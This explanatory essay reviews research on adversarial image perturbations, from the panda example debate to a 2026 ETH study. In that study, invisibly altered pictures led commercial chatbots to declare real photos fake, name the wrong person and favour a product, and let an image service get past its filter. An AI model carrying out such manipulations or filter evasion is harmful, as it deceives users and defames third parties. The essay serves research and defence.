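Researchers who defend the study of small perturbations mostly agree that the panda is not a realistic attack. Olsson (2019), in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, calls such examples a proof of concept. She argues that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake, because researchers can easily produce such mistakes. In a note introducing the post, she writes that journalists and policymakers often confuse an unsolved research problem with a real threat. Nicholas Carlini similarly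 says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that labelling a cat "guacamole" is harmless in itself but points to a weakness in all machine learning models.

In the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point. Gilmer and colleagues had argued that a model should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on a larger share of all possible inputs, but Goodfellow replied that this share is usually irrelevant. FGSM produces one altered picture for each original, a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, yet most undefended networks get that one wrong. For security, it matters more whether an attacker can find a mistake easily, repeat it and use it against other models. He also defended studying small perturbations as basic research that might help security later.

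In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small perturbations as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for robustness. It is necessary because every change that people cannot see also preserves the picture's content, so an attacker who may make any content-preserving change can use the invisible ones too. A network that fails against invisible changes will therefore also fail against this less restricted attacker.

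The test also has clear rules, which let researchers compare defences and discover when one has failed. By contrast, people often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is "harmful". Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot solve a narrow, well-defined problem after ten years, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. Even the best-defended ImageNet network described earlier loses about a fifth of its correct answers to small changes.

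This is a good argument for keeping the test as a way to expose weak models, but it is less convincing as a prediction about other problems. Rando and colleagues themselves report the objection that stopping a chatbot from doing one particular thing might be easier than making a classifier give the right answer for every picture. There is also little evidence that success on the test would carry over to other problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's team chose small perturbations as a toy problem in the hope that solving it would help with others, but the best defences had mostly been fitted to the test itself.

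### When the user sees the picture too

Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich, who took up the question "so what?" in 2026, agree that attackers could usually get what they wanted by cruder means. But people now ask chatbots about pictures that they can also see, and an invisible change helps an attacker deceive them. Visible tampering would give the user a reason to distrust the answer, whereas a user who sees a normal picture may believe a false claim because a trusted chatbot made it. The researchers call this "AI authority laundering".

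They tried four kinds of attack on commercial models.

| Aim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread false or dangerous claims | A chatbot declares a genuine photograph of a historical event fake | Success ranged from over a third of attempts to all of them, depending on the model |
| Damage someone's reputation | A chatbot names the wrong person in a news picture | Models usually failed to recognise the real person, and named the attacker's choice about a fifth to half of the time |
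| Sell a product | A shopping assistant recommends a cheap watch over a much better one | Individual demonstrations, with no overall rate |
| Get past a filter | An image service edits a picture that it would normally refuse | Most attempts succeeded |

The reputation attacks show how much harder it is to make a model give a specific wrong answer than to make it give any wrong answer. Any wrong answer was enough for the panda attack, but someone who wants to link a particular person to a crime needs a specific one.

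In these attacks the model follows its rules and its output matches what it has detected, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. The earlier experiment with an altered panda photograph, which Communications of the ACM reported, instead weakened the chatbots' refusals.

Zhang and colleagues admit that an attentive user might notice some of their changes, but point out that a false rumour can spread even if it fools only some of the people who see it. The attacks work less well on pictures with prominent text, and a long answer can give the attack away by mentioning something that isn't in the picture. In one test, models identified an original portrait and its altered copy as two different people, but picked out the altered one when the researchers asked which picture someone had manipulated.

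These admissions matter for the 2018 argument. A user who sees an altered picture online has usually never seen the original, so the picture only has to look ordinary. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a non-suspicious input, which is a weaker requirement than the one the panda image satisfies. An attacker who wants to get past a filter needs even less secrecy, because viewers are supposed to recognise the forbidden content. The seller of the watch wants to be able to deny cheating if somebody inspects the picture later. Gilmer and colleagues had counted such deniability as a benefit of subtle changes, not a strict requirement. The ETH study therefore gives a good reason to worry about small perturbations again, but it doesn't describe an attack that works only if nobody can see the change.

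The paper also demonstrates what attackers could do, but it doesn't report that anyone has done it. The researchers used well-known techniques and expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future, so most of their proposals concern the systems around the model. Platforms could limit how far a chatbot's claims about pictures spread, and help corrections reach people who saw a false claim. Cameras could cryptographically sign photographs to show where the images came from. Chatbots could also explain their reasoning, so that a user who asks about one product might notice that the chatbot is describing another.
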